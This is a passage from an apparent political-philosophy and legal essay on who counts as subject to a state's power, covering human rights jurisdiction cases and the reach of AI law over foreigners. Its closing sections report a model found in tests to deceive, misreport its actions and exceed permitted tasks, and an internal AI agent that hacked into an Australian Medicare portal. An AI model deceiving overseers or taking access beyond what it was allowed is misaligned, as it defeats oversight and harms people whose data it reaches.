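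A vote can also be worth having even if it doesn't change the result. When A votes alone, more than 3 million of the war's supporters would have to change sides to stop it. When B votes as well, a little over half a million would be enough. Supporters of the war would have to campaign among the people they propose to attack, and a government with such a narrow majority might hesitate. If A had backed the war by only 32 million to 28 million, B's votes would have defeated it by 33 million to 32 million. Andrić needs only one case in which the victims lose, but whether the vote protects them depends on the other cases too.

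### Should naked power be ended instead of shared?

The vote of 33 million to 32 million is also awkward for the power reading. If the people of B are subjects because A's army has them in its power, the principle appears to offer them a vote on whether A should attack them, but they want A not to attack. A hostage would have little use for a vote on the length of his captivity and could fairly take the offer as an insult. The vote might even make matters worse, because if the people of B took part and lost, A's government could claim that the result bound them.

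This suggests that naked power should be ended rather than shared. If so, the people covered by the power reading do have a serious complaint, but giving them a democratic say is the wrong remedy.

That is surely right about kidnapping and wars of aggression. It is also right about the commander, who should stop shooting people whether or not they have elected a council. Anyone who holds the power reading should therefore ask whether the power ought to exist at all before asking who should share in controlling it. Abizadeh's version already follows this order.

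But some power over other people is worth keeping. Nobody would tear down a dam that powers a province just because its owner could flood a village, if there were a safer way to control the gates. And some power is hard to end even if everyone wants to. In Gray's example, the United States could repeal its pollution law and still be able to pass it again the next year. To remove that ability, it would have to give up making laws about its own factories. Canadians could more realistically ask for a treaty, or for a share in controlling the power through a joint commission whose consent the United States would need.

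Even if power should end, someone has to decide how. Suppose the commander agrees to leave the town. That doesn't settle when his troops will go, who will take over the armoury, or what will happen to the residents who baked his bread. A hasty withdrawal might leave the town to a militia waiting across the river. The residents have a strong claim to a say in these decisions, because they will be in his power until he goes and will have to live with whatever he leaves behind.

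Ending naked power may also require new institutions. Nagel accepted that people have a duty to leave the state of nature, in which they live without a common political authority, at least to secure basic rights. But he denied that they have a duty to create global institutions under which his egalitarian demands would apply. Mráz argues that Nagel can't consistently hold both views, because his reasons for leaving the state of nature at home also apply between states. If he is right, ending A's power over B may require a common authority, which A and B could set up together. The authority reading would count the people of B as subjects only once such a body claimed their obedience. Until then, it would give them no claim to take part in deciding how to set up the body, even though they would be in A's power the whole time.

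Dropping a claim to obedience is enough to release someone only if the claimants have no other power over that person, as with the bishops and the woman who had left their church. If the commander drops his claim, his troops are still in the town, and he would have to withdraw them to release the residents.

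## How human rights courts treat control and harm across borders

The residents of the occupied town might have no vote against the commander, but they could try to sue his government for the shootings. Whether a court would hear the case depends on a question much like that of who counts as a subject. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, each of the 46 member states must secure the Convention's rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction". A state that has harmed people abroad usually argues that they were never within its jurisdiction, and the judges have to settle this before deciding whether the state did anything wrong.

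### Two meanings of "jurisdiction"

Jurisdiction can mean legal competence, a state's entitlement under international law to make and apply rules. A state has this competence over people on its territory and, within disputed limits, over some conduct abroad. Jurisdiction can also mean factual control. An army that has seized a province controls the people there, even if international law gives it no right to be in the province.

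In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995), a case about northern Cyprus, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can have jurisdiction over an area its army effectively controls, whether or not the state sent the army lawfully. If human rights depended on legal competence instead, an unlawful invader would have no human rights obligations to the people it conquered.

Other decisions fit legal competence better. In its 2004 opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied West Bank, the International Court of Justice approved the practice of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a worldwide treaty on civil and political rights. The Committee had applied this treaty to Uruguayan agents who arrested people in Brazil and Argentina, and also to a Uruguayan consulate in Germany that confiscated a passport. The consulate had power over the passport's owner because Uruguayan law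 let it decide whether she had valid papers, even though she was not in its physical power.

### The bombing of a television station

On 23 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a NATO missile hit the state broadcaster's building in Belgrade, killing sixteen people and seriously injuring another sixteen. One of the injured and relatives of four of the dead brought a claim against seventeen European members of NATO. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed the claim in *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others* (2001).

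The governments argued that exercising jurisdiction involves asserting legal authority, "actual or purported", over people who owe the state some allegiance or whom it has brought under its control. They added that it normally requires a structured relationship lasting some time. Because "purported" authority was enough, their position was close to Beckman's idea of de facto authority. On their account, bombing a building would not be an exercise of jurisdiction over the people inside, because the bomber's crew claims no authority over them.

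The applicants argued that a state's duties should grow with its control. Turkey ran northern Cyprus, so it owed people there the full range of rights. A state that only fires a missile can't give the people it hits a fair trial or a free press, but it can refrain from killing them. The applicants also argued that precision weapons had made it unrealistic to treat air attacks differently from a ground invasion.

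The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that jurisdiction is essentially territorial and that exceptions need special justification. On the applicants' theory, a member state would have jurisdiction over anyone it harmed anywhere in the world, and the phrase "within their jurisdiction" would no longer exclude anybody. The Court also denied that a state's duties could be "divided and tailored" to the situation, and pointed out that Yugoslavia lay outside the region the Convention was designed for.

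The argument about wording is good, since drafters don't normally add a condition that everybody meets. But it concerns what the member states agreed to in 1950, and it doesn't show that NATO lacked power over the people in the building. The Court's refusal to divide the rights, which it later abandoned, also mattered a great deal because it meant a state owed people abroad either all of the rights or none of them.

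### British soldiers in Basra

The European Court of Human Rights' *Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011) concerned six Iraqis who died in 2003, during the British occupation of south-east Iraq. British soldiers shot three of them. A woman died in an exchange of fire between a patrol and unknown gunmen, and nobody knows which side shot her. Soldiers arrested a suspected looter and, according to his father, drove him to a river and forced him to jump in. The sixth, Baha Mousa, died in a British military prison.

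The United Kingdom accepted jurisdiction only over Mousa, and only because the British army ran the prison where he was held. Its lawyer confirmed that a prisoner being driven there in a British army vehicle would come within British jurisdiction when he entered the prison's perimeter. The government argued that the soldiers had asserted military power over the suspected looter "but no more".

This is a real case of the exemption objection. On the government's view, the state was answerable for a suspect's treatment if its soldiers took him to prison, but not if they took him to a river.

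The European Court of Human Rights rejected this view. It held that a prisoner comes within a state's jurisdiction when the state has physical power and control over him, whoever controls the building. It also held that rights can be divided and tailored after all, so a state that controls one person owes him the rights relevant to his situation, even if it could not provide a whole legal system.

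The Court reasoned that the United Kingdom had taken on some of the public powers of a government in Iraq, particularly responsibility for security in the south-east. Soldiers carrying out security operations there therefore had authority and control over the people killed in those operations. The Court did not hold that soldiers control anyone they shoot. Its reasoning explains why it could include the woman who died in the crossfire, even though the fatal bullet may not have been British. The case doesn't clearly favour either reading, because the soldiers had the power to kill but were also acting as a government, so the judges didn't have to decide what a state would owe the victims of a mere raid.

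### Fighting without control of the ground

In other cases the Court has found jurisdiction over people whom state agents beat or shot outside the state's territory. In *Carter v. Russia* (2021) it found that Russia had jurisdiction over Alexander Litvinenko, a Russian defector whom Russian agents poisoned in London. It reasoned that a state may not commit violations on another member state's territory that it could not commit at home. Russia was not governing Litvinenko, and he had good reason to reject any claim to his obedience.

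In *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, also decided in 2021, the European Court of Human Rights treated shelling across a border differently, though the same reasoning would seem to cover it. The judges held by eleven votes to six that Russia had no jurisdiction over events during the five days of active fighting in August 2008, and by sixteen to one that it did have jurisdiction over what happened after the ceasefire. In the majority's view, an area is too chaotic for anyone to control while armies are still fighting for it.

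So Russia had jurisdiction over one man whom its agents poisoned, but not over villages that its forces bombarded. *The 2021 ECtHR Decision in Georgia v Russia (II)* argues that the majority's reasons seem to rest on considerations outside the law rather than on a sound interpretation of jurisdiction. Those reasons are no more convincing as an account of power, because two armies fighting over a town may both lack control of it while each has the people inside at its mercy.

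The problem became urgent after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. As ULAG, a Ukrainian group of human rights lawyers, explains, the reasoning from the Georgian case could have undermined Russia's responsibility for attacks on Ukrainian civilians and infrastructure. The European Court of Human Rights avoided this result in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), finding that Russia had jurisdiction over people affected by its military attacks on Ukrainian territory from 2014 to 2022, even in places it did not effectively control. According to the Registry's summary, the Court found jurisdiction because Russia had planned the attacks strategically, with the intention and effect of assuming authority and control, which was "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos".

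This fills most of the gap, but it relies on the attacker's purpose, which in Russia's case was to take over territory and deprive the Ukrainian government of authority there. It is less clear what the Court would say about a state that bombed its neighbour only to destroy it. On the power reading, the purpose should not make much difference, because villagers under bombardment are no safer when the attacker has no wish to rule them.

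### Emissions felt abroad

All these cases involve soldiers or agents who acted against people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights' *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024) is closer to Pollution. Six young people living in Portugal sued Portugal and 32 other states over the existing and future effects of climate change on them. They argued that each state had jurisdiction over them because its emissions gave it "control over the applicants' Convention interests", such as life and health.

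The Court accepted much of the applicants' factual case. It agreed that states have ultimate control over the activities on their territory that produce emissions, that there is some causal relationship between these activities and harm to people abroad, and that those people are outside the "democratic process" of the emitting state. It also called climate change a truly existential problem for humankind. But it held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over the applicants, because jurisdiction requires control over the person herself, not merely her interests.

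Two earlier cases supported this conclusion. In one, Belgian officials had processed visa applications made abroad. In the other, France had declined to bring home French women and children from camps in Syria, where they faced ill-treatment. The Court had held that a state does not acquire jurisdiction over someone merely because its decisions affect her abroad or because it could help her. It did find jurisdiction in the French case for a narrower right, the right to enter one's own country. The mere ability to change someone's life, which matters a lot on Pettit's theory, therefore counts for little when the Court decides jurisdiction.

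The Court's main worry, however, was that almost anyone harmed by climate change, anywhere in the world, could be within the jurisdiction of every member state. States could not foresee whom they would have to answer to, because emissions come from ordinary activities such as farming and transport, and their effects are diffuse and hard to trace to any one country.

This worry is much weaker if the harm comes from one place. A factory at the border has a known location and operator, and its owners can predict roughly where the fumes will go. The Court expressly left open how it would decide a case about more localised environmental harm across borders. Climate Action Network Europe, an environmental group that intervened in the case, had proposed a test that would suit such harm. It required that the effects be serious, lasting and foreseeable, that the state be able to control their source,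 and that the victims' own state be unable to shield itself. The test would cover villagers who live below a dam in another country, but not the grower who lost a market for her flowers.

*States' Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) argues that the judgment leaves a gap in protection. The Court had denied that there was a gap, on the ground that each state remains responsible for its own share of the problem, but this is only a partial answer. Someone in Berlin may be able to hold Germany to its share before the Court, but the young people in Portugal cannot, even if German emissions harm them just as much.

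### Control over the harmful activity

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had already taken a different view of jurisdiction. Colombia had asked it about large construction projects that might damage the marine environment of the Caribbean. In Advisory Opinion OC-23/17, *The Environment and Human Rights* (2017), it answered that a person abroad is under the jurisdiction of the state where the harm originates if two conditions hold:

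1. There is a causal link between what happened on that state's territory and the effect on her human rights.
2. That state has effective control over the activity that caused the harm.

Under the Inter-American Court's test, a state can have jurisdiction over people abroad because it controls the activity that harms them, even if it controls neither them nor the place where they live. If state A licenses a factory whose fumes poison people in state B, the test is whether A controls the factory. The court reasoned that the state where the harm originates is the one that can prevent it. It also extended jurisdiction to potential victims, so the duty to prevent harm can exist before anyone is hurt. The duty covers only significant damage, and a state can fulfil it by taking proper care, even if an accident still happens.

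The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted the test in *Sacchi and Others* (2021), adding that the state must have been able to reasonably foresee the harm. Sixteen children, including Greta Thunberg, had complained about the emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The Committee found that the children were within these states' jurisdiction, even those who lived elsewhere, but dismissed the complaints because the children had not gone to the national courts first.

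In *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court of Human Rights declined to follow either body, saying that both used a notion of jurisdiction that its own case law did not recognize. It also pointed to international rules on cross-border environmental harm. Under these rules, the harmful activity falls under one state's jurisdiction and its effects under another's, but the victims do not seem to come under the jurisdiction of the state where the activity takes place.

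The activity test is a legal relative of the power reading. It ignores whether anyone claims the victim's obedience, and it requires an identifiable state with control over the source. But it leaves out some of the conditions that distinguish power from a mere effect. A state could have effective control over a factory that it had no discretion to close, perhaps because a treaty required it to keep the factory open. The test also says nothing about whether the neighbours could easily move. It therefore identifies who is able to prevent a harm more reliably than it identifies who dominates whom. (Whether it covers people put at risk by AI built abroad depends on how far a state controls its developers and what causes the harm.)

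Two advisory opinions on climate change followed in July 2025. The Inter-American Court's OC-32/25 recognized a human right to a healthy climate and stressed procedural rights, including access to information and participation in decisions. The International Court of Justice held unanimously that customary law requires states to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate system. That duty includes regulating private companies, so a state may act wrongfully by issuing licences to explore for fossil fuels. The court did not settle when human rights treaties protect people abroad, but the customary duty applies either way because states owe it to other states. The people of B could therefore benefit from it without being within A's jurisdiction, but they would need their own government to take up the matter, and it might prefer not to.

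### Milanovic, Besson and Raible

Three legal scholars have tried to replace these conflicting decisions with a theory. Their disagreement resembles the one between the authority and power readings.

Marko Milanovic, in *Extraterritorial Application of Human Rights Treaties* (2011), argues that jurisdiction in these treaties means factual control, and that courts are wrong to confuse it with legal competence. In his view, a state has a duty to respect rights, for instance by not killing people, wherever it acts, because it can always restrain its own agents. It has a duty to protect people from others only where it controls territory, because it needs police and courts to do so. So NATO had a duty not to kill the people in the Belgrade building unlawfully, but no duty to protect them from local criminals.

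A private factory at the border is harder to classify. Protecting the people of B from it means controlling a company, which looks like the kind of duty that depends on control of territory. A doesn't control the territory where those people live, but it does control the territory where the factory stands. Milanovic limits the duty in this way because a state can't police places it doesn't control, and that reason doesn't excuse A from policing a factory on its own soil.

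Samantha Besson reaches a very different conclusion in "The Extraterritoriality of the European Convention on Human Rights" (2012). Like Beckman, she uses Raz's idea of de facto authority. She argues that a state has jurisdiction over people when it has effective power over them and also claims to give them reasons for action through its rules. Her theory combines the central conditions of both readings. It applies to the commander while his decrees are in force, but seems to stop applying when he takes down the notices. It also excludes people being bombed, as the governments wanted in *Banković*.

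So the exemption objection applies to Besson's theory too. She can reply, much as Beckman does, that killing is wrong in any case, and add that human rights have the more specific role of securing the equal status of people who live under the same political institutions. That distinction would matter to few victims. However, her theory is more attractive as an account of who should have a vote than of whom a state may not kill, because equal status under common institutions is a natural basis for a share in running them. Milanovic's theory is better suited to explaining whom a state may not kill, since control over a missile is plainly enough to create a duty not to fire it at people, but it is much less obvious that such control entitles the people within range to vote.

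Lea Raible takes a position between them in *Human Rights Unbound* (2020). She argues that human rights are based on integrity and equality, and that these values explain why public institutions owe the rights to the people over whom they hold political power. Institutions hold political power by governing through rules and decisions, so an isolated ability to hurt someone doesn't count. A single missile therefore probably wouldn't create jurisdiction, but a continuing administration would, even if nobody under it accepted its claims. Her theory resembles Fraser's and has similar difficulty with a neighbour who can ruin people without governing them.

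### From protection to votes

These decisions show that a state can owe people something because it has power over them, even if it claims no authority. Litvinenko is the clearest example. But a defender of the authority reading can easily accept this, because the courts awarded only protection from harm, and he never held that such protection depends on a claim to obedience.

The refusals don't transfer directly either. In *Banković* and *Duarte Agostinho*, the judges were interpreting a treaty between European states, and they worried about stretching it beyond what those states had accepted. A theory of who should have a vote doesn't depend on what states have accepted. But the judges also worried that a test based on effects would include almost everyone. That worry does transfer, because it is the standard objection to the all-affected principle.

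Rights to protection are also easier to divide than votes. A state that holds one prisoner abroad can owe him humane treatment without owing him schools. But a vote for a parliament gives someone a say in everything the parliament decides, including matters that don't affect her. The nearest equivalent to the prisoner's limited rights would be a say in one decision, such as when a dam releases its water.

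It might even be a mistake to expect legal protection and a vote to go together. The Court observed in *Duarte Agostinho* that people harmed abroad are outside the emitting state's democratic process, but it didn't treat this as a sufficient reason to protect them. One could argue that it is a particularly good reason. A German resident can vote against Germany's climate policy and challenge it in court, while the young people in Portugal can do neither, so they need legal protection more. On this argument, people have a claim to protection partly because they have no vote, and protecting them might make a vote less urgent.

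Human rights law sometimes requires elections. In *Al-Skeini*, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that a state in effective control of an area must secure all the rights in the Convention there, along with those in any additional protocols it has ratified. The first protocol includes a right to free elections to the legislature. In theory, then, the commander's state might owe the residents an election, though presumably to their own legislature and not to the parliament that sent him.

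The Court went further in *Matthews v. the United Kingdom* (1999). It held that the United Kingdom had violated a Gibraltar resident's rights by refusing to let her vote in elections to the European Parliament, partly because European legislation affected people in Gibraltar in the same way as laws made by their local assembly. An international court therefore required a state to give someone a vote, and it relied on the laws she lived under. The authority reading would predict this, although the Court also spoke of how the laws affected her.

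There is also a right to be heard, which gives people more than protection but less than a vote. OC-23/17 requires states to let people under their jurisdiction take part in decisions that could affect the environment, and it counts potential victims abroad as under the jurisdiction of the state where the harm originates. Together, these points suggest that A should inform the people of B about a factory at the border and listen to their objections before licensing it, though A could still grant the licence.

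## Whom AI law and AI developers claim to bind

Suppose state A forbids anyone to build very powerful AI systems without a licence. It grants one to the laboratory that endangers the residents of state B, on conditions such as testing the system and reporting accidents. On the authority reading, a nurse in B has a democratic claim to a say only if somebody in A claims her obedience. To find out whether anyone does, one has to ask the reading's six questions about each decision behind the risk. The questions come from Beckman's theory, but the applications to AI, terms of service and laws that protect laboratories are not his.

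### The licence, the licensing law and the laboratory's plans

The licence passes the first five tests. A's officials have made a decision, and the licence conditions set out what the laboratory must do. The officials claim that the laboratory ought to comply because they decided so, A's law gives them the power to decide it, and many people accept that they have this power. But their claim applies only to the laboratory. The licence requires nothing of the nurse, so she can neither comply with it nor breach it.

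The same is true of someone who lives next door to the laboratory in A. The licensing law makes him a subject because it forbids everyone within its scope to build such a system without permission, including people who will never try. Beckman makes the same point about laws against murder, which apply to people who never kill anyone.

The nurse is a subject of the licensing law only if it applies abroad, which a law about building AI in A normally wouldn't. If A had forbidden such building anywhere in the world, she would be a subject on any account that goes by a law's wording. She would also have a say on the right question, how careful people must be before they build systems that could kill her. Strangely, this means that foreigners gain a claim to a say when a state tries to impose safety rules on the whole world, but not when a state has no rules about AI, because it has then demanded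 nothing of anyone.

The laboratory makes decisions too, such as which system to train next. Beckman counts a decision as private if it is meant to regulate only the conduct of whoever makes it, however much it affects other people. But a company also claims authority over its employees, so if the laboratory ought to be democratic, its engineers, unlike the nurse, have a presumptive claim to vote on what it builds.

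### Sellers abroad and the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, applies to many people outside the Union. Article 2 covers "providers" anywhere who put AI systems on the Union market. It also covers providers and professional users in other countries if people use their system's output in the Union. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes of July 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which prints the old and new wording together, shows that the amendments did not change these provisions.

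Suppose a programmer in Nairobi sells a firm in Lyon AI software that ranks job applicants. The Act applies to her even if she has never been to Europe and works alone, since an individual can be a provider. The Union's legislators claim that she ought to follow their rules, which other rules gave them the power to make, and many Europeans presumably accept their authority. So she seems to pass all six tests.

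Suppose that A is France, B is Kenya, and the nurse lives across the street from the programmer. A laboratory in Paris is training a system that might kill them both. The Act requires nothing of the nurse. Its list includes "affected persons", but only those in the Union, and listing them imposes no duties on them. So a law can "apply to" a person without claiming her obedience. At this stage the Act may not bind the laboratory either, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, apart from testing in real-world conditions.

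### Data centres and American chips

American export rules reach people abroad in a different way, by applying to goods wherever they are. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. BIS's *Part 734* explains that a person's duties under the rules depend on whether her item or activity is "subject to" them. According to BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made product can be subject to the rules if it, or the factory that made it, is the direct product of specified technology or software. The thing that is "subject" to these rules is therefore often a chip, and people acquire duties by making it, buying it or passing it on.

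A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends this to renting computing power. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop people from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The owner or operator of a data centre must also get authorization from BIS if the data centre starts doing this later with chips it already has.

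If a Malaysian company has a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, its supplier will want to know who its customers are. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre won't provide this information, the supplier is presumed under the rule to know of a prohibited use. The company may answer simply because it wants the chips, which Beckman would call conformity. But if it later wants to rent its machines to a large Chinese customer, American officials claim that it ought to ask them first, which makes it a subject by the wording of the rule.

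Shipments of these chips to Malaysia now need a licence too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States, so the requirement applies mostly to companies whose owners are unlikely to have a vote there.

The rule also harms some companies without claiming to bind them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that factories anywhere in the world need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the chip's designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorized, so those without approval face immediate disruption. But the licence requirement applies to the factory's transfers, so the Israeli designer is in the same position as the flower grower abroad.

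### Users who accept the terms

AI developers also make rules. To open a chatbot account, a person normally has to accept terms of service, which may forbid her to use the chatbot to build weapons or attack computers. Users abroad might then be subjects of the company, much as tenants are subjects of a housing association whose rules the owners make.

Whether users are subject to an AI developer's authority depends on the terms of service. Beckman notes that a promise gives someone an exclusionary reason to do as she promised, but not a content-independent one. A user who accepts a fixed list of conditions has in effect promised to keep to that list, and the company can't add to it. But terms of service commonly let the company change them. A user who keeps her account then has to follow whatever the company decides next, which is much closer to authority, at least if some users think the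 company is entitled to decide.

Even so, few people think that customers should run a software company democratically. Cass's point about chess federations also applies here, since a user can close her account. The case for a vote would be stronger if people couldn't work or deal with their government without the chatbot, but only users would have a claim to one. A man who refuses to use the chatbot because he thinks its maker will get everyone killed would have no claim, even though people who use it for trivial tasks would.

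### The seller and the bystander

So a foreign company that makes money from AI may have a stronger claim to inclusion than a bystander whom AI may kill.

How much stronger depends on the account of scope. If the wording of a law decides who is subject to it, the programmer in Nairobi and the Malaysian company are both subjects. If the reach of coercion decides, they may be. On Beckman's own account neither is a subject, and nor is the nurse. None of these accounts gives the nurse a better claim than the sellers have under the rules for sellers.

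It is also unclear whether a company can have a claim to vote at all, which Beckman treats as a separate question. If it can't, the claim might belong to the people who own or run it. This difficulty doesn't arise for the programmer who works alone.

A defender of the authority reading could say that these claims are not odd, since they concern different decisions. The programmer would get a say in the rules for selling AI in Europe, but not in what the Paris laboratory builds. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the theory puts the programmer in charge of the nurse's safety.

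The programmer can escape the Act by giving up her European customers, but the nurse can't escape the risk. That risk fits Cass's phrase "life shaping" much better than the Act's demands on the programmer do. However, Cass's test only picks out which subjects have a claim, so it can't help someone who isn't a subject.

Companies also tend to have other ways of being heard. For example, BIS is taking comments on its November rule until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule came into force. The nurse could presumably comment too, but she is less likely than a company to have a lawyer who reads American export regulations.

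### Laws that shield the laboratory

The nurse's best hope is probably to look beyond AI law. A licence permits the laboratory to build its system, but it doesn't by itself forbid a frightened crowd to cut the power cables. Laws against trespass, sabotage and breaking into computers do that, and they bind people who have nothing to do with AI. H. L. A. Hart called duties of this kind the "protective perimeter" around a liberty.

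One can build an argument for the nurse on this. Beckman doesn't make it, but it uses his idea of subjection:

1. A's permission is of use to the laboratory largely because A also forbids other people to stop it.
2. In forbidding this, A claims that people ought to leave the laboratory alone because the law says so.
3. Some of these laws cover people abroad, since a person in Nairobi can break into a computer in Paris without leaving home.
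4. So A does claim the nurse's obedience. It claims that she ought not to interfere with the project that endangers her.
5. She is therefore a subject in this respect, and presumptively has a claim to a say.

This argument has some force, since it is reasonable to think that a state which forbids people to protect themselves owes them a hearing. A has forbidden the nurse to stop the project that endangers her, whereas nobody forbids people who live on a volcano to stop an eruption if they can. The belief condition is also easier to meet here than it was for the letter ordering people to stay indoors, because many people in B probably agree that A may protect computers on its own soil.

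The third step is harder. Whether the shielding laws bind the nurse while she is at home depends on the type of law and the account of scope:

| Account of scope | Trespass or sabotage at the site | Computer intrusion from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Wording alone | Binds her if the law names no place | Binds her if the law covers anyone who attacks a computer in A |
| Wording, with an implied territorial limit | Doesn't bind her | Binds her if A expressly claims jurisdiction over attackers abroad |
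| Reach of coercion | Binds her, since she would have to enter A to break it, and A could arrest her there | Binds her if A could get her extradited or seize something she owns |
| Exclusive legal determination (Beckman) | Doesn't bind her | Doesn't bind her |

A law against intrusion can therefore bind her on every account except Beckman's. On Beckman's account, her own state, B, decides what she may do with a computer at home. B very likely forbids her to break into other people's systems, including those in A, but then B is the state that claims her obedience, and she can already vote there. She could campaign for B to allow intrusions into dangerous laboratories, although letting residents attack computers in neighbouring countries would create other problems for B.

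### A say over the shield or over the risk

If the argument succeeds and A's law against intrusion makes the nurse a subject, she should have a say in that law. But she wants a say in a separate decision, whether the laboratory may build its system. The law would still forbid her to break into the laboratory's computers if A withdrew the licence, and it would require no more of her if A allowed a system ten times as dangerous. It also protects A's banks and bakeries, so a person in no danger from AI would have the same claim.

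A might pass a special law with heavier penalties for attacks on AI laboratories. The nurse could then be a subject of a decision about AI, but a vote on the law might not help her much. If she helped to repeal it, the laboratory could go on building with less protection, and thieves might be more willing to steal the system, which could put her in more danger.

Parliament could also put the licence and the special penalties into a single act, and one might argue that she is subject to the whole act. But her claim to a say over the risk would then depend on how parliament had divided its provisions among acts. Goodin and Arrhenius find counting laws arbitrary for much the same reason.

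The nurse's supporters have a better argument, which is that the two decisions can't be separated in this way. By forbidding her to stop the laboratory, A expects her to put up with whatever risk it creates, so A should let her help decide how large that risk may be. This is closer to her real complaint, but A could respond by dropping its claim to bind her, as the bishops could with the woman who had left their church. It could limit its law against intrusion to people in A and rely on guards and firewalls to keep everyone else out. The nurse would then have no duty to A to leave the laboratory alone, but she would still be unable to stop it, and the system would be just as likely to kill her.

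## Whether foreign AI developers hold power over the people they put at risk

The power reading can support the nurse's complaint even if nobody in A claims that she must obey them, but only if some agent holds power over her. That agent might be the laboratory, which chooses what to build, or A's government, which could stop it. Several of the leading AI companies are American, so the best evidence on who decides comes from the United States.

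### Who decides what gets built

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. As Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had found in its own tests that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", a standard that OpenAI had set itself and had judged the model against.

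People abroad may be glad of this decision, but they depended on OpenAI to make it. The decision also concerned only a release, and some of the danger may come from training a model and using it internally, which a company can do without ever selling it.

The next day President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* explains, the companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee review the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and creates no new regulation. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

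The signatories later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor may well catch mistakes that a company would miss, but the company hires the auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. None of the promised checks gives people abroad a role.

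The companies do not decide alone. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two models made by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to deny access to foreign nationals everywhere. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The government's reason was a possible way around the model's safeguards. Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* quotes Anthropic's statement that it disagreed with this reason but was complying.

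So the American government can take a model away from its users almost overnight. But the June order dealt with who could use the models, not whether Anthropic could build them. It also treated foreigners as a possible threat rather than as people the models might harm.

How much the government controls new releases is harder to establish. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished a framework for testing models in August but didn't publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. If this is right, companies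 have less freedom to release models than "voluntary" suggests, but outsiders can't check how much less.

American voters have a slower kind of influence. In the November 2026 elections, the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin, who advocates stronger rules, also reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Even a large majority of voters may therefore have to wait for the law they want.

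### The Medicare incident

A 2026 incident shows how a developer's internal work can affect people in another country. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament.

OpenAI had asked an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data.

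OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public mailbox for security tips, where nobody noticed the message until the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the company's delay at 84 days and reports that Albanese complained about the wait and the choice of mailbox.

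The harm seems to have been slight. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, and Albanese called the hack minor. We can learn little from it about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but it does show that a company can intrude on people abroad without choosing them as a target, and that these people may depend on the company to tell them. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies can currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring disclosure.

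### No threat, so no coercion

OpenAI's agent didn't threaten anyone, and neither does the laboratory in A. The laboratory doesn't want to change what the nurse does, so, like the dam's owner, it doesn't subject her to its will in Abizadeh's sense. A's law against computer intrusion may coerce her, but only with respect to break-ins, not the risk.

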